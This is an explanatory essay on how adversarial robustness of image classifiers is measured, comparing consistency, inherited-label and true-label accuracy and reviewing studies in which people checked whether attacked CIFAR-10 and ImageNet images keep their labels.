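Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. When the perturbation preserves the label, consistency is a complete oracle, because a model that is right on both inputs gives the same answer twice and passes. It isn't sound, because a model that gives the same wrong answer twice also passes. Comparison with the inherited label is both sound and complete under the same condition. If the true label changes within the ball, neither comparison is sound or complete, as with the 40 and the 10 inputs whose labels change in the 1,000-input example.

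A violation is therefore stronger evidence of a fault when the tester has better grounds for believing the relation holds. If all roads are two-way, d(x, y) = d(y, x) can be proved. If some roads are one-way, the two distances can differ, and a tester who still demands equality will report faults in a correct program. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) gives sin(x) = sin(π − x) as another relation that mathematics guarantees, and describes how researchers apply the idea to changes in data that they expect to leave a prediction unchanged. For photographs, that expectation is an assumption about how people see them.

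Equal answers can be evidence of correctness, though they don't prove it. Jung and Chang tested five small language models on mathematical word problems, whose answers are easy to check afterwards. They edited each problem once in a way that kept the correct answer, such as adding a redundant sentence, and, where possible, once in a way that should change it. They used the responses to calculate a score for each original answer. A randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time. The figure is 73% when answers are scored by the average probability the model assigned to its words.

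The edit that should leave the answer unchanged contributed most of the score, so stability helped identify correct answers. But the score also used other information, such as answer length, and Jung and Chang had to fit it on labelled answers from other models. Knowing that a model is stable isn't enough to tell how often its stable answers are right.

### Arguments in favour of consistency

Some researchers would measure consistency even if they had every label, because they want to assess stability separately from accuracy. Scher and Trügler deliberately ignore whether the original prediction is correct. The insurance company may need to show a rejected applicant that a small difference in the data wouldn't have changed the decision, whether or not that decision was correct.

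Inherited-label accuracy combines accuracy and stability, so it can hide which of the two a model lacks. The model in the 1,000-input example classifies 900 centres correctly, but 180 of those predictions are unstable, which gives it a score of 72%. A second model that classifies only 750 centres correctly, with 30 of those predictions unstable, has the same score. The first model needs better stability, while the second needs better accuracy. If 200 of the second model's 250 errors are stable, its consistency is 92%, compared with 78% for the first.

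This argument is weaker for benchmarks that already report clean accuracy. The first model's 90% clean accuracy and 72% robust accuracy imply that 80% of its correct predictions are stable. The same calculation gives 96% for the second model. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) also reports a definition of robustness as the difference in correctness with and without perturbations, which is 18 percentage points for the first model and 3 for the second. Measuring consistency as well would only add information about how stable the wrong predictions are.

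A more practical advantage is that consistency can be measured on unlabelled data. A hospital may have 1,000 scans with a confirmed diagnosis and 100,000 without one. If the measured consistency is 78%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 2.6 percentage points for the labelled set and 0.26 for the unlabelled one. The unlabelled set may also include scanners and patients that the labelled set lacks. The extra scans make the estimate of consistency more precise, but they don't show whether the consistent diagnoses are correct.

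Formal verification is another reason to use consistency rather than true labels, because a verifier can only prove statements written in mathematical form. "The prediction is the same at every point of the ball" can be written using only the network and the radius, whereas "the prediction is correct at every point" would require a formula for what counts as a cat. Consistency has less of an advantage over inherited labels, since "the prediction is 'cat' at every point" is just as easy to write once somebody has labelled the centre.

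Consistency has a clear advantage when a robustness claim must cover all possible inputs, since most of them will never be labeled. No ordinary classifier that predicts more than one class can be consistent on all inputs, but Wang, Ai and colleagues describe a solution by Leino and colleagues, who let the classifier reject some inputs. The proof, which requires no labels, must then show that any two inputs within the chosen distance get the same class unless the classifier rejects at least one of them. The rejected inputs in effect form a strip between the classes.

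### When the original label is the right one

In some applications, the user wants the true label of the original input, not that of the perturbed input. The corrupted-instance comparison is named for such cases. Wang, Webb and Rainforth discuss one such case, in which a self-driving car's sensors record the surroundings imperfectly.

A program reports a fever at 38.0 °C or above. A patient has a temperature of 38.2 °C, but the thermometer shows 37.8 °C. The doctor wants to know about the patient, so the right answer is still "fever" and the proper reference is c(x), even though c(x'), the correct label for the displayed number, is "no fever". If the patient's temperature really had fallen to 37.8 °C, the program would receive the same number and "no fever" would be right. An evaluator can't tell from the input alone whether a perturbation represents an error in the recording or a change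 in the thing recorded, and so has to decide which one to assume.

When the perturbation is a recording error, a changed prediction always indicates a problem, because the patient has only one correct diagnosis. Scher and Trügler estimate how likely such a change is for an individual input. If a thermometer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, a patient at 38.2 °C has a 16% chance of a reading below 38.0 °C, which would lead to a missed fever. For more complicated models, they draw many random errors and count the changed predictions, which is practical only for inputs with few variables.

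Even the best classifier can't correct every recording error. If one patient at 38.2 °C and another at 37.8 °C both get a reading of 38.0 °C, the classifier receives identical inputs and must give both patients the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The evaluator will count that wrong answer as a failure, although only a better thermometer could prevent it.

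## How far consistency can differ from true-label accuracy

Consistency, inherited-label accuracy and true-label accuracy agree when the model classifies every centre correctly and no perturbation in any ball changes the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the first condition "initial correctness" and the second "truth proximity". Under both conditions, h(x), c(x) and c(x') are the same label, so comparing h(x') with any of them gives the same result.

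Real evaluations rarely meet both conditions on every input. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32% of the unperturbed images, and nobody has checked every ball for label changes. But the scores can differ only on inputs that violate at least one condition, so the number of such inputs limits how far apart the scores can be.

### Bounds on the differences

The only inputs that pass for consistency and fail for inherited-label accuracy are the stable errors, and no input does the reverse. Every stable error is a misclassified centre. If e is the clean error, or one minus clean accuracy, then

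0 ≤ consistency − inherited-label accuracy ≤ e

In the 1,000-input example, 60 stable errors produce a difference of 6 percentage points, and the limit is 10 points because 100 centres are misclassified. The difference can range from zero, when every wrong prediction is unstable, to the limit, when every wrong prediction is stable. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" reaches the limit. On a test set with ten equally common classes, its consistency is 100% and its inherited-label accuracy is 10%, so the difference is 90 percentage points, which equals its clean error.

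The evaluator already knows e from the ordinary test, so this bound requires no extra measurement. It is 6.32 points for the best CIFAR-10 model. For the best CIFAR-100 model, which misclassifies almost a quarter of the unperturbed images, it is 24.78 points, and consistency is a much poorer substitute for inherited-label accuracy.

For the comparison with true labels, let t be the share of inputs whose true label changes somewhere in the ball. Around all other inputs, c(x') equals c(x) at every point, so the two accuracies give the same result there. They can differ only on the share t:

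|inherited-label accuracy − true-label accuracy| ≤ t

In the example, the true label changes around 40 of the stable inputs and 10 of the unstable ones. If it stays constant around the other 950, t is 5%, but the accuracies differ by only 3 points.

The two bounds combine into one for consistency and true-label accuracy:

−t ≤ consistency − true-label accuracy ≤ e + t

The difference in the example is 78 − 69 = 9 points, within the limit of 15. The lower limit is −t because a model that fails the consistency test on an input can still match the true label only if that label changes along with the model's prediction. In Gourdeau's odd-or-even example, t is 100% and the perfect classifier reaches the lower limit.

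Unlike e, t is usually unknown. To estimate it, people must label perturbed inputs, or the test designer must know the true labeling rule. If people label only the images that an attack returns, they will tend to underestimate t, because an input counts toward t if the true label changes anywhere in its ball, and the attack returns only one point from each ball. Increasing the radius cannot decrease t, since the larger ball contains the smaller one.

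Even a small t can change a ranking. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench scores 73.71% and MeanSparse scores 73.10%, a difference of 61 images. Suppose the true label changes somewhere in the balls around 62 images on which the top model passes and MeanSparse fails, and nowhere else. Under true-label accuracy, the top model now fails on all 62, because it keeps its prediction when the true label changes. MeanSparse already failed on those images, so its score stays the same and it moves ahead, although t is only 0.62%.

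A low clean error doesn't keep true-label accuracy close to consistency either. Diochnos and colleagues studied strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of 10,000-bit strings, an adversary who may flip about 117 bits can reach a wrong answer from half of all strings, and one who may flip about 234 can do so from 99%. This holds for any such classifier and any true rule, because in so many dimensions even a set containing 1% of the strings lies close to most of the others.

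Suppose the correct answer is "no" for 99% of these strings and the model always answers "no". Its consistency is 100% and its inherited-label accuracy is 99%, but its true-label accuracy at 117 flips is at most about 50%. Almost all of the difference comes from t. Diochnos and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind don't cover the distributions that produce images or voices.

### Monotone conjunctions

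Diochnos and colleagues compared the three definitions using monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" if every bit on a given list is 1 and "no" otherwise. Because the ground truth is itself such a rule, the true label of any perturbed string can be calculated. The same is true of linear models with a known ground truth. They measured robustness as the average number of bits an adversary has to flip to cause a failure.

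Suppose inputs are strings of 100 random bits, and the true label is 1 only when 5 particular bits are all 1. A model has learned to predict 1 only when those 5 bits and 45 unnecessary ones are all 1. It is wrong when the 5 bits are all 1 and at least one of the 45 is 0. This happens for about one string in 32, so the model's clean accuracy is 96.9%.

If |h| is the number of bits on the model's list, prediction-change robustness is

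|h|/2 + 2^(−|h|)

On average, half of the 50 bits are 0, and the adversary has to change every 0 to 1 before the answer changes from "no" to "yes". The tiny second term covers the strings for which the model already answers "yes", where one flip is enough. The result is about 25 flips.

Error-region robustness is at most one more than the length of the shorter list, so at most 6 flips here, and the average is about 2.5. The adversary changes the true label to "yes" by setting the zeros among the 5 relevant bits to 1. At least one of the 45 unnecessary bits is almost certainly 0, so the model still outputs "no", which is now wrong. The prediction-change measure does not count this kind of error, which is called excessive invariance.

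Using the inherited label barely helps, since corrupted-instance robustness is still about 24.3 flips. It is slightly below 25 only because the model misclassifies 3.1% of strings before any flips, and those strings have a distance of zero.

A perfect model would instead list exactly the 5 relevant bits. Its error-region robustness is infinite, since no number of flips leads to a wrong answer. Its prediction-change robustness is 5/2 + 1/32, or about 2.53. Measured by prediction change, the perfect model is about a tenth as robust as the one with 45 unnecessary bits.

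The same reversal can occur with shares of inputs. Gourdeau proves that when the adversary may flip one bit, a model that always answers "no" has a lower corrupted-instance risk than the true rule, whichever bits the rule checks. If the true rule answers "yes" only when 5 particular bits are all 1, one flip can change the true label when all 5 are 1 or exactly one is 0. This covers 6 of the 32 possible combinations of those bits, so t, the share of inputs whose true label can change, is 18.75%.

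| Model, one flip allowed | Consistency | Inherited-label accuracy | True-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule, 5 bits | 81.25% | 81.25% | 100% |
| 5 relevant and 45 unnecessary bits | almost 100% | 96.9% | 81.25% |
| Always "no" | 100% | 96.9% | 81.25% |

For the true rule, the difference between the two accuracies equals t exactly, so the bound can't be tightened in general. Gourdeau also describes the case where the radius is so large that the ball contains every possible input. The best model by inherited labels then gives every input the same answer, even though the true rule is still the best model by true labels.

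Ordinary training also produces models with too many bits on their lists. Diochnos and colleagues tested FIND-S, a standard algorithm that starts with all 100 bits on the list and deletes a bit whenever it is 0 in a training example labelled "yes". They ran each experiment 500 times with 7,232 training examples. If the truth depends on 20 bits, only about one random string in a million is a "yes", so the training set almost never contains one and the algorithm keeps all 100 bits. The model's clean error is close to zero. It takes about 50 flips to change its prediction, but only about 10 to make it wrong.

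Another algorithm in the same experiments swaps bits in and out of a short list of at most 8 bits. When the true rule uses 20 bits or more, this algorithm's three robustness values are nearly equal, at about 4 flips. Measured by prediction change, the FIND-S model is about 12 times as robust as the short-list model, but measured by true labels it is about 2.5 times as robust.

The choice of comparison also affects how much training data robust learning seems to need. In *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) cite proofs that robust learning takes only polynomially more examples than ordinary learning under the corrupted-instance comparison. They also prove that, under the error-region comparison, some problems require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, although ordinary learning of the same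 problems doesn't. The learner has to make its error region extremely small, because even a small one lies close to nearly every input.

### The claimed trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Models that resist attacks better often classify fewer unperturbed images correctly. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways of training networks on CIFAR-10. With normal training, the network classified 93.81% of unperturbed images correctly, but 0% under a ten-step attack. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has changed, lowered accuracy on unperturbed images to 83.51% and raised accuracy under attack to 43.51%.

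*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern across 18 ImageNet models. According to its fitted formula, the perturbation at 80% accuracy is about two thirds smaller than at 60%. The paper explains this by saying that a model has to react to finer differences to tell apart similar classes, such as dog breeds.

Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem where it is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has a large number d of weak features. Each weak feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted slightly towards the label, by η.

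With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. An adversary who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift that mean to 0.03 in the wrong direction, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

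Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on the data distribution they study, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from cases where the strong and weak features point to different labels. Without an attack, the strong feature points to the wrong label for 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those cases. The attack reverses the weak features on every input. For the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, the features then disagree in the same way as before, so the classifier can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

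The proof uses inherited labels, so the classifier has to return the original input's label even after the adversary has replaced nearly all the evidence for it. Suppose the original label was +1, the strong feature is still +1, and the average of the weak features is now −0.03. Under the problem's probabilities, the odds are about 3.5 million to one that an input with these values has the label −1. If an input's true label means its most likely label, the perturbation has changed the true label, and a classifier that switches to −1 is correct.

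By that standard, the classifier that always picks the most likely label has a true-label accuracy of 100%, and the trade-off disappears. Diochnos and colleagues cite this result and make the general point that correctness can conflict with robustness under the corrupted-instance definition, but a perfect model has no error-region risk. The theorem is still relevant when the user wants the label of the original input, as with the faulty thermometer reading, because the conflict is real in those cases.

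### Distances between images of different classes

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off isn't inherent in image classification, because images of different classes are too far apart to make it unavoidable. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, so that balls of radius r around them don't overlap. In four datasets, they measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table uses pixel values from 0 to 1.

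| Dataset | Attack limit | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, any two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by at least 54 levels in some colour value. Balls of radius 8 around them therefore can't overlap, since their centres would have to be at most 16 levels apart. Exceptions in other datasets include an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels and three pairs of duplicates in Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues excluded these and a few very noisy images.

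Every r-separated problem provably has a classifier with 100% inherited-label accuracy at radius r. This classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest member is closest. Suppose x belongs to the class "cat", so its distance to that class is zero and its distance to every other class is at least 2r. If x moves by up to r, it is still at most r from "cat" and at least r from every other class. The classifier still outputs "cat", apart from possible ties at exactly r.

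In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classes are not separated, because the weak features can take any value in either class. Their theorem also requires an adversary who can move each weak feature by at least the distance between the two class averages. Yang and colleagues conclude that existing training methods cause the trade-off in image classification, and their CIFAR-10 results provide some support. On its training images, the adversarially trained network reaches 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93.5% accuracy under attack. On the test images it reaches 83.51% and 43.51%, so the network can be accurate and robust on images it has seen but doesn't generalise well.

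Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation, switches off random parts of the network during training. It raised the accuracy of their most robust CIFAR-10 network from 48.58% to 52.32% under attack and from 84.46% to 84.69% on clean images. A normally trained network is still about 9 points more accurate on clean images.

The proof shows that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Constructing the nearest-class classifier requires knowing every possible member of each class, while a real learner has only a sample. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that, for one family of separated problems, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, while the number needed for ordinary learning doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

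None of these distances shows that the true label is constant inside the balls. Yang and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest image of another class *in the dataset*, but a perturbed image is not in the dataset, and nobody has labelled it. The same problem arises with the program that reports a fever at 38.0 °C or above. Suppose a dataset contains two patients, one at 37.8 °C labelled "no fever" and one at 39.8 °C labelled "fever". They are 2 °C apart, so balls with a radius of 0.5 °C are far from overlapping. Yet the ball around 37.8 °C extends to 38.3 °C, so it includes temperatures that count as a fever.

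The nearest-class classifier changes its answer halfway between the two patients, at 38.8 °C. At this radius, its consistency and inherited-label accuracy on them are both 100%, but its true-label accuracy is 50% because it wrongly answers "no fever" at 38.3 °C. The theorem is correct, but it guarantees only that the prediction matches the inherited label.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that their theorem covers every image the underlying distribution could produce, but they measured only a finite set. They write that images of different classes may lie close together, but that such images must be rare enough not to appear in the test sets. More data could test that claim, but it wouldn't determine the true labels of perturbed images, which an adversary computes and a camera may never produce.

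Tsipras and colleagues' results hint that an image's true label can change at a smaller distance than the gaps between differently labelled images in the dataset suggest. They attacked robust CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation limit of 0.125, or 32 levels, and report that the resulting images often look like members of another class. They write that perturbations of this size can truly change what an image shows. The nearest differently labelled training image is much further away, at 54 levels. But they relied on their own impression of example images rather than a labelling study, and their limit was four times the usual 8 levels, so their results don't show that labels change within the usual limit.

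### The ceiling from overlapping classes

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Yang and colleagues. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a problem. This error is above zero if identical inputs can have different labels. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could also show a dog from behind.

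Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness increases the Bayes error. The requirement gives each input's label to every point in the ball around it, so where balls from different classes overlap, the same point receives conflicting labels. They describe the result as a blurred version of the original distribution and prove that its Bayes error is never lower than the original's.

Conflicts can arise even if every input has one certain label. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the true class changes at 5, and the adversary may move an input by up to 0.5. A classifier that also switches at 5 has 100% true-label accuracy. But the adversary can move any input between 4.5 and 5.5 across 5, where the prediction no longer matches the inherited label. These inputs are a tenth of the total, and moving the switching point doesn't reduce the share, so inherited-label accuracy can't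 exceed 90%.

Zhang and Sun calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% when perturbations are limited to 2/255, a quarter of the limit on RobustBench. The best published result of 2023 was 62.84%, so they conclude that there is still room for improvement on this dataset.

That ceiling is supposed to hold for every possible classifier, but the top RobustBench model appears to exceed it. The model withstands the known attacks on 73.71% of images at 8/255, and a smaller ball could not lower that score. The two figures could both be right if the attacks missed failures on more than 600 of the 10,000 images, but it is more likely that the ceiling is too low. Zhang and Sun had to estimate how each class is distributed over 3,072 dimensions from a few thousand images per class, and the amount of overlap they find depends on that estimate.

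They anticipate the objection that real classes are well separated, and reply that photography and compression lose information and that people gave more than a third of the CIFAR-10 test images conflicting labels in the 2019 labelling project. The conflicting labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because each image received about 51 judgements. If people clicked the wrong class by accident only 0.8% of the time, about a third of clear images would still get at least one conflicting label.

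When Zhang and Sun also required correct predictions at sampled neighbouring points, the certified accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network fell from 60.12% to 54.26%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, it fell from 73.78% to 41.66%.

If the neighbours' labels were reliable, the CIFAR-10 result would mean that about a tenth of the certified images have a wrong prediction somewhere in a ball of radius 2/255. Those labels can't come from the dataset, because its nearest images of different classes are 54 levels apart. They presumably come from the same estimated distributions as the ceiling, so the drop of almost 6 points is no more certain than the ceiling.

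## Checking with people whether attacked images keep their labels

People can look at a perturbed image and judge whether it still fits its inherited label, which distances between images and estimated distributions can't show. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had people check labels this way for their own WideResNet-94-16, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench.

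### The audit of the top CIFAR-10 model

The model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, and Bartoldson and colleagues saved the original and attacked versions of each. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions on a web page, in batches of 100, at home or in the office over several days. For each image they had to pick one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, with no "cannot tell" option, and mark their confidence as low or high. They labelled each original after its attacked version.

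GPT-4 was a fourth labeller for the attacked versions. It had to choose one of the ten classes listed in its prompt and give a confidence level. GPT-4 gave the dataset's label to 1,160 of the 2,629 images, or 44%. The three people averaged about 64%, and their accuracy on the originals was about 25% higher than on the attacked versions.

The team called an attacked image valid, meaning it had kept its label, if at least two of the four labellers chose the dataset's label or if one chose it with high confidence. They used this rule because someone who can't recognise an image may still guess its label correctly. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

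In 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model. The paper calls these images deceptive. One of them showed a horse before the attack and looks like a dog after it. The other 61% are ambiguous and show no clear object. The weaker attack used during training turned the same horse into something between a horse and a dog, so some of the training images may also have had the wrong label.

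Removing the 727 invalid images leaves 9,273. The model is right on 7,371 of them, so its score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The paper also estimates human accuracy at 90.46%. It assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, and adds the roughly 1,675 failures that the average team member labelled correctly. Excluding the invalid images raises the estimate to 96.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted, from many training runs, that model accuracy under attack would level off near 90% regardless of computing power. They take the agreement between this prediction and the 90.46% estimate as evidence that label changes prevent anyone from reaching 100%.

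But 90.46% doesn't measure how robust people are, as the paper notes. The attack searched for images that fool this network, and nobody can run AutoAttack on a person. Images that fool a different model would have given a different figure.

### How reliable the count of 727 is

Some of the 727 images may have been unrecognisable before the attack. The team labelled the originals too, but the rule for validity uses only the labels of the attacked versions. The 2,629 failures also include the 632 images that the model misclassifies before any attack. RobustBench's program doesn't attack these, so their "attacked" versions were identical to the originals unless the team changed that step.

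Other features of the audit make the count too low. Suppose an attacked image looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each of the four labellers picks one at random. The probability that at least two pick "horse" is 11/16, or 69%, and the image then counts as valid even if everyone reports low confidence. An image also counts as valid if one labeller confidently picks "horse" and the other three pick "dog".

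The web page told the labellers that the images were perturbed. A person who knows this and sees a dog with a strange texture may work out that it used to be a horse. In a preliminary test, GPT-4's accuracy rose by about 5% when the prompt mentioned that some images might have been attacked. All three labellers also belonged to the team whose model was being tested. The paper acknowledges that three labellers are few, and the team put some of the images online as a public quiz so that others could add their answers.

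The most serious limitation is that nobody relabelled the 7,371 images that the model got "right". If the attack made a horse look like a dog and the model still answered "horse", the answer counts as a success on the leaderboard and is never checked, so auditing only the failures can raise a model's score but not lower it.

Removing the invalid images may also raise the score too far. The attack returned only one image from each ball, and a smaller change might have fooled the model while the picture still clearly showed a horse. The model may therefore still have real failures around the 727 removed images. If the labellers were right, each of the other 1,902 balls contains an image with an unchanged label that the model gets wrong, so the model's true-label accuracy is at most 8,098 out of 10,000, or about 81%.

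### Which models' attacks change what people see

Attacks on robust networks can change what people see, though attacks on ordinary networks rarely do. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested both kinds of attack on 119 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw an ImageNet photograph for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine animal classes, such as dog, bird or crab. The perturbations came from four versions of the same network, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at different strengths.

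The researchers limited the Euclidean distance between the original and the perturbed image. At a distance of 30, people shown perturbations computed from one of the robust networks chose a different class from the original in about 90% of their answers. Perturbations of the same size from the normally trained network had almost no effect. When the researchers used a robust network to shift an image towards a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

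A distance of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but far outside the usual limit for robustness tests. Changing all 150,528 colour values of an ImageNet image by RobustBench's limit of 4/255 gives a Euclidean distance of only 6.1. People chose the target class more than 10% of the time only once the steered perturbations reached a distance of about 9. The study therefore doesn't show that RobustBench's ImageNet scores contain many label changes.

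On the smaller CIFAR images, attacks within the usual limit of 8/255 may change the true label. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within this limit on a defence that combines predictions from several image resolutions can change the class people perceive in CIFAR-100 images. It criticises benchmarks for counting these attacks as successful.

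*Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) tested ScoreAG, an attack designed to preserve the label. ScoreAG uses an image generator to change a picture until a classifier mislabels it, while keeping the picture close to the original and typical of its class. Sixty people recruited through the online platform Prolific labeled 200 images, 50 of each of four kinds. They could answer "Other / I don't know", and they saw the attacked images before the unattacked ones. The table compares the majority label with the intended class.

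| Images | Classifier correct | Majority of people correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real, unchanged | 98% | 100% |
| Real, attacked | 2% | 94% |
| Generated, no attack | 94% | 94% |
| Generated to fool the classifier | 0% | 70% |

Three of the 50 attacked photographs lost their label, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. Their average Euclidean distance from the originals was 0.68, compared with the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. People recognised all the unchanged photographs, so the three losses probably come from the attack. Among the generated images, 6% had the wrong majority label even without an attack, so the attack accounts for at most 24 of the 30 percentage points lost.

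The 6% can't replace the much higher rate in the audit by Bartoldson and colleagues, because Kollovieh and colleagues used a different attack and, as far as their training settings show, a classifier without adversarial training. If the pattern that Gaziv and colleagues found also holds on CIFAR-10, inherited labels become less reliable as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining failures are images whose true label has changed. We therefore can't use an audit of one model to correct the score of another.

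### Images that were unclear before the attack

The uncertainty scores that *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* derives from the 2019 labelling project give an idea of how many originals were already unclear. The score of an image is

uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the dataset's label) + (largest share for any other class)

If 90% of people say "cat", 10% say "dog" and the dataset's label is "cat", the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.2. An even split gives a score of 1, and if everyone says "dog" the score is 2. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2%, or 200 images, score above 0.7. The paper mentions some 400 apparently mislabelled images with scores above 1.2, which is inconsistent with only about 200 scoring above 0.7.

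If about 200 originals were seriously unclear, and all of them were among the 727 invalid images, more than 500 others would still have become unrecognisable or misleading only after the attack. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and rules.

Models fail more often on unclear images. For the robust models that the paper took from RobustBench, the misclassified images have an average uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Leaving out the most uncertain 2% of images raised one model's robust accuracy from 59.5% to 60.4%. If the model had failed on every image left out, its accuracy would have risen to 60.7%, the maximum possible.

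The paper also uses the uncertainty scores to estimate the highest robustness that a realistic model could reach. It assumes that the model misclassifies at least 8% of unperturbed images and that these errors have an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. It then searches for the set of errors with the fewest test images within 8/255 of it. The best set found has about 18% of the images within that distance, so the estimated limit is 82%. Without the condition on uncertainty, the estimate is 90%. Both figures describe true-label accuracy, but people labelled only the original images, so neither figure measures how often an attack changes the label.

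### Models as labellers

Nobody seems to have repeated the CIFAR-10 audit with a large group of outside labellers. The bigger human studies of 2025 and 2026 measure other things. For *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues recruited 346 people to rate how noticeable the changes from six attacks were. People noticed the changes from all six, but a person can see that a car has been recoloured and still call it a car. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four of the six attacks as modified, so *SCOOTER* suggests using it for a first check before a human study.

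Using a model to assign the labels is riskier. If GPT-4 had been the only labeller in the CIFAR-10 audit, 1,469 of the 2,629 images would have seemed to lose their label, about twice the 727 that the team counted. A newer model may do better than that 2023 version of GPT-4, but the evaluator has to test this by comparing its labels with people's.

A robust image classifier is a particularly poor substitute for people when checking labels, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They generated 1,008 images, each of which made two robust ImageNet classifiers predict different classes with high probability. Sixty people chose between the two classes, with ten answers per image. Seventeen other robust models agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3%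 of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. The images were designed to cause disagreement, so these rates don't apply to ordinary photographs. But an attack also selects images on which a model is likely to be wrong, so an audit that used a robust classifier to check labels would face a similar problem.

An evaluator who knows how often a labeller makes mistakes can correct for them. Suppose the labeller flags a share q of all images as having the wrong label. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of wrong labels that it flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of correct labels that it flags by mistake. If s is the true share of wrong labels, then q = TPR · s + FPR · (1 − s), and therefore

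s = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a model flags 30% of the images, catches 80% of the wrong labels and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, the estimated share of wrong labels is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 33%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) applies this formula to unperturbed images from difficult benchmarks, with two models as judges and one person's answers as the reference. On one group of images, the judges caught 65% of the wrong labels with no false alarms, and the corrected estimate was that 47% of the labels were wrong. On the benchmark ImageNet-A, they caught only 7% of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged 1% of the correct ones. The correction is useless there because the two rates are so close that changing q by one percentage point shifts the estimate by about 17 points.

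### How to run a label audit

The evaluator should draw one sample from the successful attacks and another from the unsuccessful ones, excluding images that the model misclassified before they were perturbed. The first sample shows how many of the counted failures are label changes. The second can reveal cases where the model kept its answer although the true label had changed. For each unsuccessful attack, the evaluator has to save the perturbed image that came closest to changing the prediction. The second sample will still miss many label changes, and attacks that aim to change the true label find more of them.

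Annotators should see the perturbed image without the original or the model's prediction. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), however, five annotators saw both versions and decided whether they showed the "same item". Someone who has just seen a picture of a horse will recognise the horse more easily in a distorted copy, so this comparison can't show what people would see in the copy alone. The simplest solution is to use two groups of annotators, so that nobody sees both versions of an image.

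People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people abstract patterns that a network had classified as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Asked to choose between the network's label and a random one, people chose the network's label 74% of the time. In another experiment, participants saw slightly altered handwritten digits and had to say which other digit a machine had classified each one as. Most matched the machine's answer more often than chance, although earlier research had found that people still read the original digit.

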